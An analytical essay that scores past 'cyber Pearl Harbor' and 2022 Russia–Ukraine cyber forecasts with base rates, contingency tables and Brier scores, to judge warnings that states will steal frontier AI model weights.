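# What past cyber predictions say about warnings that states will steal AI model weights

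## What is being scored, and by what rule?

Security researchers warn that a state will steal the weights of a frontier artificial intelligence (AI) model. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a frontier model is among the most capable of its time. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both companies are at or just below level three on a five-level scale of weight security. A company at level three can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers.

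For more than thirty years, some experts have predicted catastrophic cyberattacks, often under the name "cyber Pearl Harbor", that did not happen. Others played down state hacking that turned out to be larger than they had allowed. People can therefore cite the past either to dismiss the warning that states will steal AI model weights or to worry about it, so the question is how much that past should count. Here, an alarmist prediction is a forecast that a cyber harm will be severe or soon, and a deflationary prediction is a forecast that it will be absent, rare or minor. Neither label implies that the forecaster was wrong.

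### What a thief would get

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out more or less random, and training on an enormous amount of data adjusts them little by little until the output becomes useful.

All the expense lies in finding the right values for the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), points out that weights embody all the data, better algorithms and huge amounts of computing power a developer has put in. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose developer keeps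 the weights private, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anyone rebuilding such a model would have to pay for all of this again. According to RAND, someone with a copy of the weights needs only the architecture (the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run the model. In 2024, that computing power cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). RAND judged the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thought a thief might be able to work it out from the weights anyway.

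The developer also cannot supervise a stolen copy or recall it. According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many safeguards sit in the weights themselves, so whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards. A thief would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that, as Bengio and colleagues note, give companies a reason to be careful.

Two properties of weights help the defender. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that a company can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, whereas know-how is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The weight files are also large. They already ran to terabytes in 2024, and RAND expected their size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. But a thief who does get the file has the whole model at once.

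### Disruption, espionage and pre-positioning

People who argue about "cyberattacks" often mean different things by the word. A disruptive operation is hacking meant to stop, damage or destroy systems. In December 2015, for example, hackers cut the power to parts of western Ukraine for several hours, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over it. An espionage operation is hacking meant to copy information unnoticed. For example, hackers stole millions of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, a theft that became public in 2015 and that US officials blamed on China.

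Pre-positioning means gaining lasting access to a system so that it can be disrupted later. The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state. In a February 2024 advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners reported that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers collected passwords, studied the networks and then did very little, which the agencies called "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage". In a companion statement published by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024), officials described a strategic shift in Chinese activity from espionage to preparing for possible disruption.

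Stealing model weights would be an espionage operation, which damages nothing and works best when the victim never finds out. A "cyber Pearl Harbor" would be a disruptive operation, and that difference matters when drawing lessons from past cyber predictions.

### Which past cases are comparable?

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. Weather forecasters calculate it by dividing the number of cases in which the event occurred by the total number of cases (University Corporation for Atmospheric Research training slides, 2018). If the temperature fell below freezing on 30 of 120 mornings, the base rate of freezing mornings is 25%.

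Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts once issued 20 dated warnings about state hackers, and 7 came true. Deciding which past cases are comparable is much harder than dividing 7 by 20. The set of cases chosen is called the reference class.

| Reference class (invented figures) | Warnings | Came true | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state cyber operations | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Disruptive operations only | 12 | 1 | 8% |
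| Espionage operations only | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Espionage against well-defended companies | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Theft of a frontier model's weights | 0 | 0 | none |

A sceptic who files a new warning about weight theft under "cyber scares" might use the 8%, while someone who files it under "secrets that states want" might use the 75%. Both have done the sum correctly and disagree only about which row the warning belongs in. They could also set warnings aside and count the valuable secrets that states have tried to steal, then ask how many the states got, which would give a different number again.

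CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, cautions in its guide to checking forecasts that pooling unlike cases can hide differences in performance and bias the result towards the most common kind of case. In the invented table, the twelve disruption warnings lower the figure for the whole set. The remedy is to split the cases into groups of similar ones, but each group then needs enough cases to give a meaningful result. The "well-defended companies" row is probably the closest match to a frontier AI developer, and it contains only two cases.

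An analogy can also settle the choice before anyone has counted anything. *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security* (Betz and Stevens, 2013) describes how analogies carry meaning from one subject to another. Talk of a "digital 9/11" brings with it urban catastrophe, a violated homeland and the political reaction that followed. The paper counts such comparisons as a typical tool of threat inflation, or presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Sceptics can misuse analogies too. If they call the weights warning "another cyber Pearl Harbor", they assign it to the disruption row without an argument.

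### The scoring rule

The same rule applies to alarmist and deflationary predictions. A prediction counts only if it names an event and a date clearly enough for outsiders to judge whether it came true. "A state will steal the weights of a frontier model by the end of 2028" passes if people agree on what counts as theft. The test here is confirmed weight theft, meaning unauthorised copying of a closed model's weights that the developer, a government or a court has publicly acknowledged. Meteorologists similarly turn "strong wind" into a yes-or-no question by setting a threshold, and CAWCR gives 50 knots as an example.

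Each scoreable forecast gets one of four marks: *true*, *false*, *late* or *undecidable*. *Late* means the predicted event happened, but after the predicted date. *Undecidable* means the public evidence does not settle the matter, for instance because two governments give conflicting accounts of the same incident.

Claims that something could happen go on the list but get no score. According to *AI Security Priorities*, adversaries who steal weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". That may well be right, and may be a good reason to spend money on security, but there is no date on which it could be marked false. The reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic also get no score, because they describe a weakness and do not forecast a theft.

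Once the marks are in, the forecasts fall into a two-by-two table.

| | Harm occurred by the date | Harm did not occur by the date |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast of harm** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Forecast of no harm, or much less harm** | Miss | Correct reassurance |

A late warning counts as a false alarm because the harm did not occur by the predicted date, but it stays marked as late so that readers can see how far off it was. This rule slightly favours the deflationary side, since someone who said the harm would not occur by 2015 is scored as right even if it occurred in 2016.

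The table gives two simple ratios. The hit rate is the share of actual harms that someone predicted, and the false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no harm followed. CAWCR's made-up year of rain forecasts has 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct forecasts of no rain. The hit rate is therefore 82 out of 105, or 78%, and the false alarm ratio is 38 out of 120, or 32%. Neither figure means much without the other. *Contingency Table*, Newcastle University's guide to flood forecasts, points out that a forecaster can raise the hit rate by issuing more warnings.

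The share of correct forecasts is an even worse guide when the event is rare. In the 1880s the US meteorologist John Finley made 2,803 yes-or-no tornado forecasts, and 96.6% of them were correct. If he had forecast "no tornado" every time, 98.2% would have been correct. Similarly, a commentator who predicts every January that no cyber catastrophe will happen that year will build up a long record of correct forecasts, mainly because such catastrophes are rare.

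Some forecasters give probabilities, and for them there is a finer measure, the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a confirmed weight theft by a certain date. If no theft occurs, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If a theft occurs, it is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

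One such score shows very little, since a 20% forecast is compatible with either outcome. An average over many forecasts is more informative, but rare events still distort it. If one catastrophe occurs in fifty years, a forecaster who puts the chance at 0% every year averages 0.02, which looks excellent even though they never warned of the catastrophe. A forecaster who gives the base rate of 2% every year does only slightly better, at 0.0196. Meteorologists therefore often use the Brier skill score, which measures how far a forecaster beats the base rate. CAWCR notes that this score is unstable for small sets of forecasts, and there are few dated probabilities about state hacking.

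Accuracy also differs from usefulness. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where missing an event is so harmful that forecasters may be justified in deliberately over-warning, despite the many false alarms. A poor score alone does not show that a forecaster gave bad advice.

### Limits of the rule

Vague predictions go unscored, and so do conditional ones. In the Volt Typhoon advisory, CISA and its partners judged that the hackers were preparing for disruption "in the event of a major crisis or conflict" with the United States. This warning is serious and fairly specific, but it isn't scored because it has a condition instead of a date. The scored predictions are therefore not a fair sample of what experts believed. They come disproportionately from people who were willing to commit themselves, some of whom were more careless than their colleagues. A bad record among dated predictions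 doesn't automatically discredit the unscored ones, though it doesn't vindicate them either.

A warning can also prevent the event it predicts if people act on it. Say an expert predicts that a state will steal a company's weights within two years. The company reads the warning, moves the weights to isolated servers and cuts the number of people with access, and the hackers fail. In the table this is a false alarm, exactly like a warning about hackers who never existed. Companies may already be responding to such warnings. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, November 2026) reported that AI companies were recruiting from the intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. If no theft follows, the table alone cannot show whether the warnings were mistaken or whether they worked. To tell which, we need other evidence, above all of failed attempts and of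 defences built because of the warning. Without it, anyone whose prediction failed could claim that the warning prevented the theft. Reassurance can have the opposite effect, since a company that believes it is safe may neglect its security.

Secrecy also makes predictions of espionage harder to score than predictions of disruption. A power cut is visible at once, so the record of disruptive operations is fairly complete. Spies try to leave no trace, and some hackers stay undetected for a long time. CISA and its partners found signs that Volt Typhoon had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. Anyone scoring predictions in the third year would have marked a correct warning about those networks as false and a mistaken reassurance as correct. The problem may be worse for model weights, because a theft counts only once it is publicly acknowledged, and a company that discovers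 one has reasons to keep quiet. Marking a forecast of espionage *false* therefore means that nothing has come to light so far, and later evidence can overturn that mark.

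## Did the predicted "cyber Pearl Harbor" ever happen?

No publicly known cyberattack up to December 2026 matches the catastrophe that US officials have warned of since the 1990s. Most of their warnings had no deadline, so nobody can score them. But the research firms IDC and Gartner, the Pew Research Center and the Black Hat security conference all published forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

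### The phrase from 1991 to 2012

The phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" compares a cyberattack to Japan's surprise attack on the US naval base at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, which killed about 2,400 Americans and brought the United States into the Second World War. Several people have a claim to have made the comparison first. *Winn Schwartau*, a short biography in the Journal of Information Warfare, credits Schwartau, a security specialist, with coining "electronic Pearl Harbor" while testifying before Congress in 1991. *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Straub, 2021) lists three other claimants.

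The journalist David Perera, whose history of the phrase appears in Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf*, found no public use of it before June 1996. That month John Deutch, then CIA director, warned that hackers could launch Pearl Harbor-style attacks on vital US information systems. Jamie Gorelick, the deputy attorney general, gave a Senate subcommittee her own warning in July.

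Doubters appeared almost as early. George Smith wrote in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that the menacing scenarios had not yet come true. James Lewis, a former technology official in the Clinton administration, first saw the phrase in 1995. OODA Loop reports that he later said the world had since then had more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks, but no big headlines about cyberterrorism.

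The best-known prediction of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" comes from Leon Panetta, US secretary of defense from 2011 to 2013. He had already used the phrase many times, according to Garamone (2012), in *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense*, but he explained it most fully in a speech to business leaders in New York on 11 October 2012. Panetta (2012), in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, said that a hostile state or an extremist group could seize control of critical switches, then derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. In the worst case, the attackers would do several of these at once and combine them with a physical attack. He said the resulting "cyber Pearl Harbor" would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life" and paralyse the nation.

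Panetta did have some evidence. Two months earlier, a virus called Shamoon had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. He also said intruders had got into the control systems of American infrastructure. But he said only that the catastrophe could happen, and he gave no date. He did call the situation "a pre-9/11 moment", which suggests he expected something soon. In 2019 he repeated the warning in much the same terms.

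### What the phrase has meant

*Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), by Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton, uses rhetorical and content analysis to trace the phrase from 1991 until just before Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. Lawson and Middleton found that its meaning stayed largely stable over those 25 years. Speakers nearly always meant catastrophic physical damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power, water and transport. Government officials gave most of the warnings, and news media repeated them uncritically. The officials were often vague about who would attack and often offered no supporting evidence.

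Lawson and Middleton also argued, in an article for C4ISRNET, that the phrase did harm because constant worry about doomsday had clouded Americans' view of actual threats, including the Russian operation of 2016. That is harder to establish, because a study of speeches and news stories can't show what people would have noticed if they had said something else. Not all officials talked this way. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Congress before the 2016 election that a "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat.

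Straub disputes that the phrase had a stable meaning. Smith's 1998 scenario had blackouts, dead telephones and a looted treasury, but no physical destruction. Other writers have used the phrase to mean a cyberattack that accompanies a conventional war, or simply complacency. People have applied it even more loosely to real events. The director of the National Security Agency used it for North Korea's 2014 hack of Sony, and commentators used it for the theft of US personnel records and for SolarWinds, a Russian espionage operation that came to light in December 2020. In *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't*, Lawson and Valeriano (2020) objected that neither the records theft nor SolarWinds came anywhere near the death and destruction the phrase usually implies, and that a real cyber Pearl Harbor "would be tough to miss".

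For scoring purposes they are right, because if any large theft of data counted, the warning would have come true many times and would never have been much of a warning. The fair test of Panetta's prediction is his own description of physical destruction, loss of life and a paralysed country. Lilja, Eishayea and Huskaj also work from his definition, using a framework that Huskaj built on it.

### Six forecasts with deadlines

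In December 2002, IDC predicted that a major cyberterrorism event would occur in 2003. The firm expected the event to disrupt the economy and bring the internet "to its knees for at least a day ..." (Frauenheim, 2002). IDC made its ten yearly predictions by polling its analysts, who numbered more than 700. John Gantz, its chief research officer, thought the coming war with Iraq would "galvanize hackers", and said the company usually got seven out of ten predictions right.

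Gantz left open whether the attackers would break into a network, flood it with traffic or physically attack key equipment. But he predicted a specific effect, so the forecast is easy to score. The closest event in 2003 was Slammer, a self-spreading program that clogged parts of the internet for several hours in January. It did not bring the internet down for a day, and nobody has tied it to terrorists, so IDC's forecast was *false*.

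For *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014), Pew Research Center asked whether, by 2025, a major cyber attack would have done "widespread harm" to a country's security and its ability to protect itself and its population. Pew defined widespread harm as significant loss of life, or property loss, damage or theft in the tens of billions of dollars. Of the 1,642 people who answered, 61% said yes and 39% said no.

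Pew called these people experts, but most may not have been experts on state hacking. Pew Research Center (2014) invited more than 12,000 people, partly through mailing lists, and says the results describe only those who chose to reply. About 19% called themselves research scientists, and a third gave their main area of internet interest as "other".

The written answers were also less clear-cut than the percentages. Dave Kissoondoyal, a company head whom Pew counted as a yes, wrote that he "would not say" such an attack would have happened, but that the risks would be there. Some people said yes partly because they thought major attacks had already occurred, and cited Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Those who said no pointed to better security, the threat of retaliation, and hype from people who profit from fear.

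The 61% is the share of people who answered yes, not a probability. Someone who was 55% sure and someone who was 99% sure would both have answered yes, so we can't calculate a meaningful Brier score. Treating every answer as completely certain would give an average score of 0.61 if the attack did not happen and 0.39 if it did. Both are worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Whether the attack happened depends on how the damage is counted. The usual candidate is NotPetya, a destructive Russian program that spread around the world in 2017 and cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate. That is less than "tens of billions", and the losses were spread across companies in many countries. But the estimate is rough, and Pew's definition also includes theft. The losses from all the trade secrets that states stole over the decade might well pass the threshold, although Pew asked about "a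 major cyber attack", not a decade of them. Counting only a single attack is the more natural reading and would make the forecast false. But there is no agreed way to count the damage, so the forecast is marked *undecidable*.

In June 2017, Black Hat, which holds a large security conference in Las Vegas every year, asked 580 security professionals who had recently attended whether they agreed that "a successful cyber attack on US critical infrastructure" would occur in the next two years. *Portrait of an Imminent Cyberthreat* (Black Hat, 2017) reports that 60% agreed, including 20% who agreed strongly, while 30% were neutral and 10% disagreed. In 2018, the share who expected an attack reached 69% in a survey of more than 300 professionals. Black Hat (2018) announced this as a rise of "almost 10%" but didn't repeat the deadline. The first forecast ran out in mid-2019, and the second ran out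 in mid-2020 if the two-year window still applied.

Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as a successful attack. Black Hat's list of critical infrastructure industries included government, healthcare and finance. In March 2018, the city government of Atlanta was disrupted by ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. Read literally, the forecast came true that month. But criminals were already hitting hospitals and public offices before 2017, so on this reading the respondents predicted only that such attacks would continue. Black Hat seems to have meant something bigger. It found the result surprising because so few attacks had affected US critical infrastructure, and its press release, Black Hat (2017), called the "successful cyber attack" a "major breach".

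An attack on that scale came in May 2021. Criminals used ransomware to infect the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and restarted it five days later. By then, drivers in several southeastern states were queuing at petrol stations that had run dry. The attack happened almost two years after the first Black Hat window closed and about a year after the second, so both forecasts are marked *late*. The respondents had also worried more about states than about criminals seeking a ransom. In 2018, more than 40% saw a large state such as Russia or China as the greatest threat.

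Two months after the Colonial shutdown, Gartner (2021) predicted that by 2025 attackers would have "weaponized operational technology (OT) environments to successfully harm or kill humans". Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, such as valves and turbines. Gartner also predicted that fatal attacks of this general kind would cost more than $50 billion by 2023. Its announcement gave no probability or method for either forecast.

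The two forecasts make an odd pair, because the $50 billion one required people to have died two years before the other's deadline. It was plainly false, since no publicly known set of fatal attacks has cost anything close to $50 billion, which is about five times the estimate for NotPetya.

The forecast about harming or killing people is harder to judge. In June 2024 criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. The death was linked to a cyberattack, but it may not fit Gartner's wording, because the criminals locked a laboratory's information systems and did not turn industrial controls against anyone.

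In January 2024, hackers attacked industrial controls in the Ukrainian city of Lviv and cut off the heating to about 600 apartment buildings for almost two days in freezing weather. No death caused through industrial controls was publicly known by the end of 2025, so Gartner's forecast would be false if it had said only "kill". But it said "harm or kill", and Gartner didn't define "harm", so the mark is *undecidable*.

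| Forecast | Deadline | Strict reading | Generous reading | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2002: major cyberterrorism event | End of 2003 | False | False | *False* |
| Pew, 2014: widespread harm to a nation | 2025 | False | True | *Undecidable* |
| Black Hat, 2017: attack on US infrastructure | Mid-2019 | Late | True | *Late* |
| Black Hat, 2018: same, if the window carried over | Mid-2020 | Late | True | *Late* |
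| Gartner, 2021: people harmed or killed | 2025 | False | True | *Undecidable* |
| Gartner, 2021: $50 billion from fatal attacks | 2023 | False | False | *False* |

None of the six predictions came true on time under the strict reading, but four did under the generous one. People can therefore cite this record for or against later warnings, depending on which reading they choose. The count also overstates the amount of evidence, because Black Hat asked largely the same group nearly the same question two years in a row, and both Gartner forecasts come from a single announcement.

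### Capability, resilience and defence

Defenders of the warnings say that a catastrophe was possible even though it did not happen. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* (2012), Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, argued for judging adversaries by their capabilities rather than their intentions. On that basis, he said, anyone with a really strong cyberespionage capability could cause something that would feel like a cyber Pearl Harbor. Spying and sabotage begin with much the same kind of break-in, and a spy who controls a network can usually also damage it.

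Baker's point has held up fairly well, since Volt Typhoon's quiet presence in American energy and water networks is an example of capability without an attack. But his argument supports only the claim that an attack could happen. To predict one by a certain date, a forecaster must also judge whether anyone wants to carry it out, and Baker set that question aside.

John Arquilla, a professor of defense analysis at the Naval Postgraduate School, thought Panetta had the wrong metaphor. In 1941 much of the US Pacific fleet lay in one harbour, where a single raid could reach it. Arquilla saw no equivalent in cyberspace, because engineers had designed the internet to keep working after losing many of its parts. He still thought that attacks on civilian infrastructure could virtually cripple armed forces that depended on it. The Colonial shutdown gives some support to both views. One company's pipeline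 was a single point of failure for much of a region's fuel, but supply returned within days and the country was never paralysed.

Lewis, the former Clinton official, took a position between them. He found it hard to think of a cyberattack that would kill many people, but easy to imagine one that caught the country unprepared. He also doubted that a blackout would help the attacker, because it might galvanise Americans as Pearl Harbor had. Lewis disliked the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor", and a group he belonged to once offered a pizza dinner for a better one, but none of the suggestions, which included "Digital Dunkirk", caught on.

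Another defence is that the warnings helped prevent the attacks they predicted. When Panetta made his prediction in 2012, he also asked for money, new powers and a law, and described work already under way: a military Cyber Command, better ways of tracing attackers and more than $3 billion a year of Pentagon spending on cybersecurity. Some of this may have prevented or deterred attacks. John Robb, a former special operations pilot, saw the same facts as evidence that the threat was being inflated, and called "digital Pearl Harbor" a term for getting budgets.

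Panetta said in his speech that without the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 the country "will be vulnerable", and that there was no substitute for comprehensive legislation. Congress never passed the bill, and the catastrophe he predicted still did not happen, so the measure he considered essential cannot have prevented it. Other defences may have helped, but we would need evidence of attacks they stopped before crediting them.

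### Poland in December 2025

In one such public case, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attacks took place on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes them as purely destructive, compares them to arson and attributes them to a group that others have linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) reported that two security companies, ESET and Dragos, attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group.

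The hackers got into the wind and solar farms through internet-facing security devices that did not require a second proof of identity, and found equipment that still had its factory-set passwords. They loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, which made them restart repeatedly, and deleted the files on others. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska, Poland's power system would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

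The large heating plant had better protection. Intruders had been active in its network as early as March 2025, and someone had copied its entire database of user accounts in July. In December the hackers sent out a program designed to destroy the data on the plant's computers, but security software on those machines detected and blocked it.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, disclosed another attack that December, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The hackers got in through a private mobile network and shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The operators reacted quickly and no customer lost heat. So even disruptive operations can stay partly hidden for a while if nobody outside the plant notices the effect.

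The Polish attacks met only one of Panetta's three conditions, physical destruction, and only on a small scale, with the hackers ruining some control equipment. Nobody is known to have died, and the country carried on as normal. The attacks support Baker's view, because a capable group tried to do serious damage to a country's energy supply in midwinter, but also Arquilla's, since losing control of 30 sites hardly affected the grid.

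### The autumn of 2026

The following autumn, hackers targeted hundreds of companies and institutions in a spree that some called "Black October", according to *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026). North Korean hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft of its kind ever, though below the tens of billions in Pew's question. Other hackers raised the temperature of freezers across Europe and at US military bases until the food spoiled. *Hackers are targeting refrigerators worldwide, US agencies warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that US officials suspected an Iran-linked group of the attacks on the bases. The freezer attacks had a physical effect through industrial controls, the mechanism Panetta and Gartner had in mind, but spoiled food is much less serious than derailed trains.

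In November Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. Ma notes that they reached the part of the system that controls the rest, from which they could in theory track spare parts or check the status of aircraft. Nobody had said publicly who the hackers were or whether they took anything. As far as is known, the intrusion was serious but not disruptive.

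The days from 12 to 17 November looked more like the predicted "cyber Pearl Harbor". The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026) lists at least eight American systems that failed in that time. Microsoft 365 went down, Chase bank had problems, and the Federal Aviation Administration halted takeoffs nationwide. The administration tried to calm the public, according to *Former acting head of CISA explains recent disruptions* (Brest, 2026), but an outage and an attack can look the same while they are happening.

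*Inside the U.S. Plan for a 'Black' Level Cyberattack*, a newsletter (BagheeraAltered, 2026), describes a six-step US government scale for cyberattacks. The top level, "Black", which would cover a "cyber Pearl Harbor", means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. The best-known November failures had more ordinary causes. A software bug dating from July contributed to the Microsoft outage, and the flights stopped because a flood of network traffic had destabilised ageing equipment.

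## What did forecasters expect of Russian cyber operations in 2022, and what happened?

In the three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, analysts wrote down what they thought Russian hackers would do if Russia invaded. Conditional forecasts normally go unscored, but Russia did invade, so these can be scored from the date of the invasion, whereas most warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" had no date attached.

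Forecasters had good reason to expect major Russian cyberattacks. Russian hackers had already cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 and released the NotPetya malware there in 2017. Many experts also believed that states had held back their worst cyberattacks only because they were not at war, according to *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (Kerr, 2023), a study for the US research organisation CNA. Kerr quotes *New York Times* reporters who wrote that most early tabletop exercises about an invasion had begun with overwhelming cyberattacks on Ukraine's internet and perhaps its power grid.

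### "Russia could" and "Russia will"

Many of the best-known warnings were only about what Russia could do. On 21 December 2021, Keir Giles of Chatham House, a British foreign affairs institute, wrote that a destructive "cyber onslaught" could hit military command systems or civilian infrastructure and push Kyiv into concessions. Earlier that month, an unnamed Biden administration official had said that Russia could choose a sweeping cyber and disinformation campaign over a traditional invasion. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly* (Kostyuk and Gartzke, 2022) treats both statements as versions of the theory that hacking can replace military force. Neither statement is scored here, but Russia did send in its army, which suggests its leaders did not think hacking would be enough.

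In January 2022, Erica and Shawn Lonergan wrote in Good Authority's *What do Russia's cyber moves mean for the Ukraine crisis* that the cyber intrusions then under way might be preparation for an invasion, or might be a way for Vladimir Putin to look tough without invading.

Other analysts made firmer predictions. In December 2021, William Courtney and Peter Wilson of RAND wrote in The Hill's *Expect 'shock and awe' if Russia invades Ukraine* that an invading Russia "would likely employ massive cyber and electronic warfare tools" along with precision missiles to make Ukraine's defences or its will to fight collapse. Sceptics later quoted this line as an example of cyber hype, which is a little unfair, because Courtney and Wilson predicted a massive attempt but left open whether it would succeed. In the same article, they called a similar Soviet hope in Afghanistan wishful thinking and warned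 that Russia could suffer heavily if Ukraine did not break.

On 12 January, Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, made a narrower claim in *Preparing for Inevitable Cyber Surprise* (Healey, 2022). He wrote that if Russia attacked in the coming weeks, "the opening salvo is likely to be with offensive cyber capabilities". This forecast covers when cyber operations would occur, but not how much damage they would do.

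The boldest forecast came from James Lewis, the former Clinton official who had found it hard to imagine a cyberattack that killed many people. On 18 February, the blog post *Russian cyber warfare waiting in the wings* (2022) quoted him as saying that if the Russians were going to invade, "they will launch cyber attacks to disrupt Ukraine's whole critical infrastructure". His reason was that Russian military doctrine called for such attacks, under the name "pre-conflict shaping". Lewis thought the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was holding its best tools in reserve and could turn off Ukraine's electricity within minutes.

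Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, expected cyber operations to play a supporting role to the army at best. In a January interview, The Record's *Why this threat intelligence expert believes cyberattacks aren't Ukraine's biggest concern*, he said he did not expect a significant cyberattack on the power grid, because Russia had other ways to cut the power. He also put the chance of an invasion within two to three weeks at 95%. The invasion came later than that, so this forecast is *late* and has a very poor Brier score of 0.90, even though he was closer to the truth than anyone who thought Putin was bluffing.

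On 27 January, Tom Uren (2022) called cyber war "a pundit's mirage" in the security newsletter *Srsly Risky Biz*. He doubted that destructive hacking would give Russia its advantage, and thought hackers would help more by gathering intelligence for troops in the field.

Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk made the fullest sceptical argument in *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'*, published in War on the Rocks on 8 February. They predicted that cyber operations would "remain of secondary importance" and bring Russia marginal gains at best. Their less-quoted prediction was that the main cyber threat would be accidental, from malicious software that spread beyond its target, as NotPetya had.

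Forecasters disagreed partly about whether past operations were a good guide to what Russia would do in an invasion. Maschmeyer and Kostyuk judged that, of five major Russian operations in eight years of hacking in Ukraine, only NotPetya had done large-scale damage. The two that cut power had done so for about six hours and 75 minutes. They also cited statistical tests on thousands of cyber and military operations between 2014 and 2016, which had found no significant correlation between the two. They reasoned that an invasion would involve the same hackers, skills and kinds of target, so they saw no reason to expect a different result. Healey thought such a record could mislead because it came from the fairly peaceful decades after the Cold War, and a state fighting for a core interest might take risks it had always avoided.

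### What the hackers did

The attacks began before the invasion. In January hackers defaced about 70 Ukrainian websites, and two days later Microsoft found a program called WhisperGate on government computers. It looked like ransomware but corrupted files permanently. Microsoft caught it before it did serious damage. In February hackers disrupted PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest commercial bank, which restored its services within hours.

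On 23 February, the day before the invasion, the GRU released several wipers, programs that erase a computer's data. Matthias Schulze and Mika Kerttunen, in a 2023 paper for the German foreign policy institute SWP, list government, IT, energy and financial organisations among the targets.

About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, the GRU attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the US company Viasat. The hackers disabled tens of thousands of the modems that customers used to connect to the satellite. Those customers included Ukraine's armed forces and households in several other European countries. Thousands of German wind turbines also lost their remote connection.

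Nobody has settled how much the attack helped the Russian army. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later said there was no information that the attack had worsened communications within the military, and other officials said satellites were only a backup. SWP points out that Ukraine has an interest in playing down the damage. Two experts' assessments of the attack contrasted with their earlier forecasts. Alperovitch, who had told people not to overplay cyber, called it perhaps the most strategically impactful cyber operation in wartime history. Lewis, who had predicted havoc, said it gave Russia no military advantage.

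On 28 March an attack on Ukrtelecom, a national internet provider, cut its connectivity to 13% of the pre-war level. The company took about 15 hours to restore service, according to *The Hidden War in Ukraine* from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

The most dangerous known attempt came in April. GRU hackers had planted Industroyer2, a new version of the program that blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016, in a power company's network and set it to run at a fixed time. Ukrainian defenders and outside specialists disabled it before then. The Heritage Foundation (2022) reported that the attack could have cut off power to 2 million people. Serhii Demediuk, a Ukrainian security official, had correctly predicted in January that Russia would target the energy sector.

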